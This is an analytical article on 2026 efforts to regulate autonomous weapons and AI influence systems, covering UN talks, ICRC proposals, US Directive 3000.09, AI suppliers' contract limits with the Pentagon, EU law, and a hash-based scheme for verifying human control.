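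Dropping "predictability" and three other terms is a retreat from the July text, but the December text didn't include them either. The narrower reference to law may matter more in practice. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so the report wouldn't cover a police force that used such a weapon against a crowd.

According to in den Bosch, the report still requires that people can understand the use and likely effects of these weapons in different circumstances, which preserves part of the requirement to understand the system. But it's hard to see how a commander could understand the effects of an unpredictable weapon, and without traceability it will be harder to say afterwards who should have known better.

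Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The report creates no new law. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that each "must" in the text only restates duties that each state already has. Turkey has not joined the 1977 protocol that contains many of the modern rules on attacks, so on its reading, Turkey can be bound to do less than Austria under the same sentence. Turkey also said the group's work shouldn't become the basis for a treaty.

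### The arguments over a treaty

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. He thought these weapons could reduce the harm war does. He also called human control important, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

He was right that attacking civilians is illegal with any weapon. The claim about reduced harm is a prediction that armies could test but mostly haven't. If every state defines human control for itself, no state can break the rule, so Russia's support for the principle commits it to little.

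The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. The proposal is defensible because autonomous weapons are changing quickly, and a rule based on today's sensors might ban a safe use or allow a dangerous one. Guidelines are also easier to revise than a treaty. But five years is a long time for a technology already in use, and a state under attack can ignore guidelines.

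Austria argued that without common rules, countries will interpret the law differently and weaken it. It also said another mandate to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

The number of states that support new rules on autonomous weapons depends on what one counts. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty. Of these, 70 belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the talks take place, and they make up about 55% of its 128 members. By mid-November, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own tally had risen to 98, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on rules, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United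 States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained.

A vote in New York commits a government to less than a treaty would, and the states with the most relevant weapons industries are the most reluctant. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules in November. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. China's position is unclear. It abstained in October, but Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

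### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people. It thinks that in almost any realistic battle, a weapon that targets people would risk killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, which are allowed to use lethal force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

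For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes restricting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Many other things are lawful targets only while an army uses them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A munition that recognises buses can't detect when the bus has stopped being a military objective, a problem that doesn't arise with a tank. The December draft limited these weapons to "military objects", but the July draft dropped this limit.

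Neither proposal would stop a warship's gun from firing automatically at incoming missiles. The ban on targeting people would rule out a drone that hunts soldiers by their outline, but not one that looks for propane tanks, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently did. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature would rule that drone out, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature.

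Such rules would deprive armies of a useful capability. A drone couldn't choose for itself to attack a commandeered lorry or infantry storming a trench, even though both are lawful targets. A person could still mark the lorry and let terminal guidance finish the attack, but an army short of soldiers and facing heavy jamming might not find that good enough.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The talks continued informally.

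Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that proposal was weakened. It first became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

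Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from corridor conversations, but news agencies reported the same outcome. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Stanciuc adds that a group of government experts will report back that year and that the decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, though it doesn't exclude one either.

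Diplomats quoted in the Romanian summary thought Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept. Neither approach produced the treaty that some states wanted.

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a binding text again in 2028. States could negotiate elsewhere, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia never joined that treaty. A strict treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also begin without the countries that build most of them. It might still discourage buyers and pressure allies, but it wouldn't bind the armies whose drones are the main worry.

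### Does public conscience reject these weapons?

The December draft repeats the Martens clause, an old principle that civilians and combatants remain protected by, among other things, "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Campaigners argue that the public finds autonomous weapons unacceptable and that this should count in law.

Polls seem to support them. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries, conducted around the end of 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. But in surveys like this, pollsters ask about the weapons in general and don't tell respondents how well the weapons work or what the alternative is.

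Survey experiments vary those details at random. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American troops, and more supportive of developing them when other countries or armed groups might do so. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether the machine made more or fewer mistakes than a weapon operated by a person. They found only limited evidence that people worried about human dignity were more opposed.

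Many people seem to object to these weapons because they expect the machine to kill the wrong person, and would object less if it didn't. It is therefore too strong to claim that the public rejects the weapons however well they perform. This doesn't yet justify armies using them, because the better machine in a survey is hypothetical. It also doesn't affect the dignity argument, which is about what is owed to the victim and doesn't depend on how many Americans agree with it.

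### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 is more detailed than anything the UN talks have produced. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and calls for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A weapon should complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask an operator for input. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface and use it to switch functions on and off.

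Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't ban any category of autonomous weapon, including those that target people.

The policy has quite strong requirements for understanding the system and limiting it in advance. Its requirements for the moment of use are weaker, since it sets no minimum time or evidence for a decision to attack. As internal policy, it binds the department's own personnel and contractors, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has asked for notice of changes and for reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the department approves.

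The 2023 version was still current in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its agreement with the Pentagon. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. If the command leads to many more weapons, the senior reviewers may have less time to review each one.

### What a supplier can refuse

Companies can also set limits through their contracts. In 2025, Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded permission to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

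Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be needed for defence. He objected that today's AI models aren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving that. The Pentagon replied that the law, not the company that sold the tool, should determine how the armed forces use it.

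Both positions have merit. Few people would want a chief executive to choose which lawful operations an army may carry out. But the law on autonomous weapons is so loose that "any lawful purpose" excludes very little, and the supplier may know better than the customer where its model fails.

At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a firm out of defence work. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. But in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

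In the meantime, OpenAI reached its own agreement, which bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so this clause restricts them less than it may seem to. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, which makes them hard to use in a drone that has to work without a radio link.

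Contract terms give a supplier some power to stop the use of its model, because it can withhold the model or end the service. They give it much less knowledge of how the model is used, since it may see little of what happens on a classified network. Drones like those found in Ukraine run small models on a cheap onboard computer and do not need a large language model, so a refusal by one AI company probably matters less for them than for software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets.

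### European rules for influence systems

The EU's rules on influence systems are binding law. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

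Because the effect is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that a person or the software meant to cause the harm. The false message that polls close at six is deceptive and can change what voters do, but a court would still have to decide whether losing one's vote is significant harm. A chatbot that uses accurate arguments isn't covered, however persuasive it is.

The Act's rules on human oversight match the four parts of control more closely than anything in the UN report. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to influence how people vote, but not tools that only help organise a campaign and produce nothing voters see. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. But EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

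Disclosure duties began to apply in August 2026. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. People must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception is sensible because it encourages human review, which covert campaigns skip. In experiments, though, labeling policy arguments as AI-written did little to reduce their persuasiveness.

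The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This excludes autonomous weapons and probably some influence campaigns run by armies and intelligence services. The Act does cover a consultancy that sells the same software to political parties. In theory, it also covers a foreign operator whose output people in the EU see, but regulators would have to identify the operator before they could fine it.

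The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by regulating the platforms. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated abuse. They must also pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

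This law gives others a way to interrupt an influence campaign and holds a company accountable if it fails to act. It does not make the campaign's operator understand or supervise his own system. The strictest duties mostly don't apply to smaller services or private chats.

The UN does not seem to be holding negotiations on influence operations comparable to the weapons talks. The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on countering disinformation, and the Global Digital Compact of 2024 contains commitments on trustworthy information, but neither is binding. A treaty would be difficult because governments disagree about how to distinguish propaganda from free speech, and several run covert campaigns themselves.

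### Who could check

A rule gives outsiders little assurance if only the people it restricts can tell whether they are following it.

| Rule | Strongest part of control | Weakest part | Whom it binds | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN report of September 2026 | Limits set before launch | Time and information to decide | Nobody beyond existing law | Each state checks itself |
| Directive 3000.09 | Understanding, through testing and training | Time and information to decide | The US defence department | Its own officials, and Congress in part |
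| Suppliers' contract terms | Power to withhold the model | Knowledge of how the customer uses it | The customer | The supplier, if it can see the use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Understanding and power to stop | A responsible person, if the operator is hidden | Civilian suppliers and users | National authorities, from December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | Power to interrupt a campaign | The operator's understanding of his own system | Very large platforms | Auditors, researchers and the Commission |

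Compliance with rules on autonomous weapons is especially hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that determines whether a person has to confirm the target. An army could show inspectors the setting that requires confirmation and change it the next day. The December draft did not address this problem. It called for internal investigations of incidents and encouraged states to voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews, with allowances for secrecy.

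The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way around the problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and the command to engage. It would have to publish only a hash of the record, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If a strike later came under suspicion, the army would show the record to inspectors, who would compute the hash again. If the hashes didn't match, they would know that someone had changed the record after the attack.

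The scheme protects military secrets and makes it hard to fabricate a record of a human decision months later. It wouldn't catch an army that faked the record from the start or never registered the attack, so inspectors would also need wreckage and witnesses. A genuine record with accurate times would at least show whether the operator had looked at the target for 10 minutes or 20 seconds.
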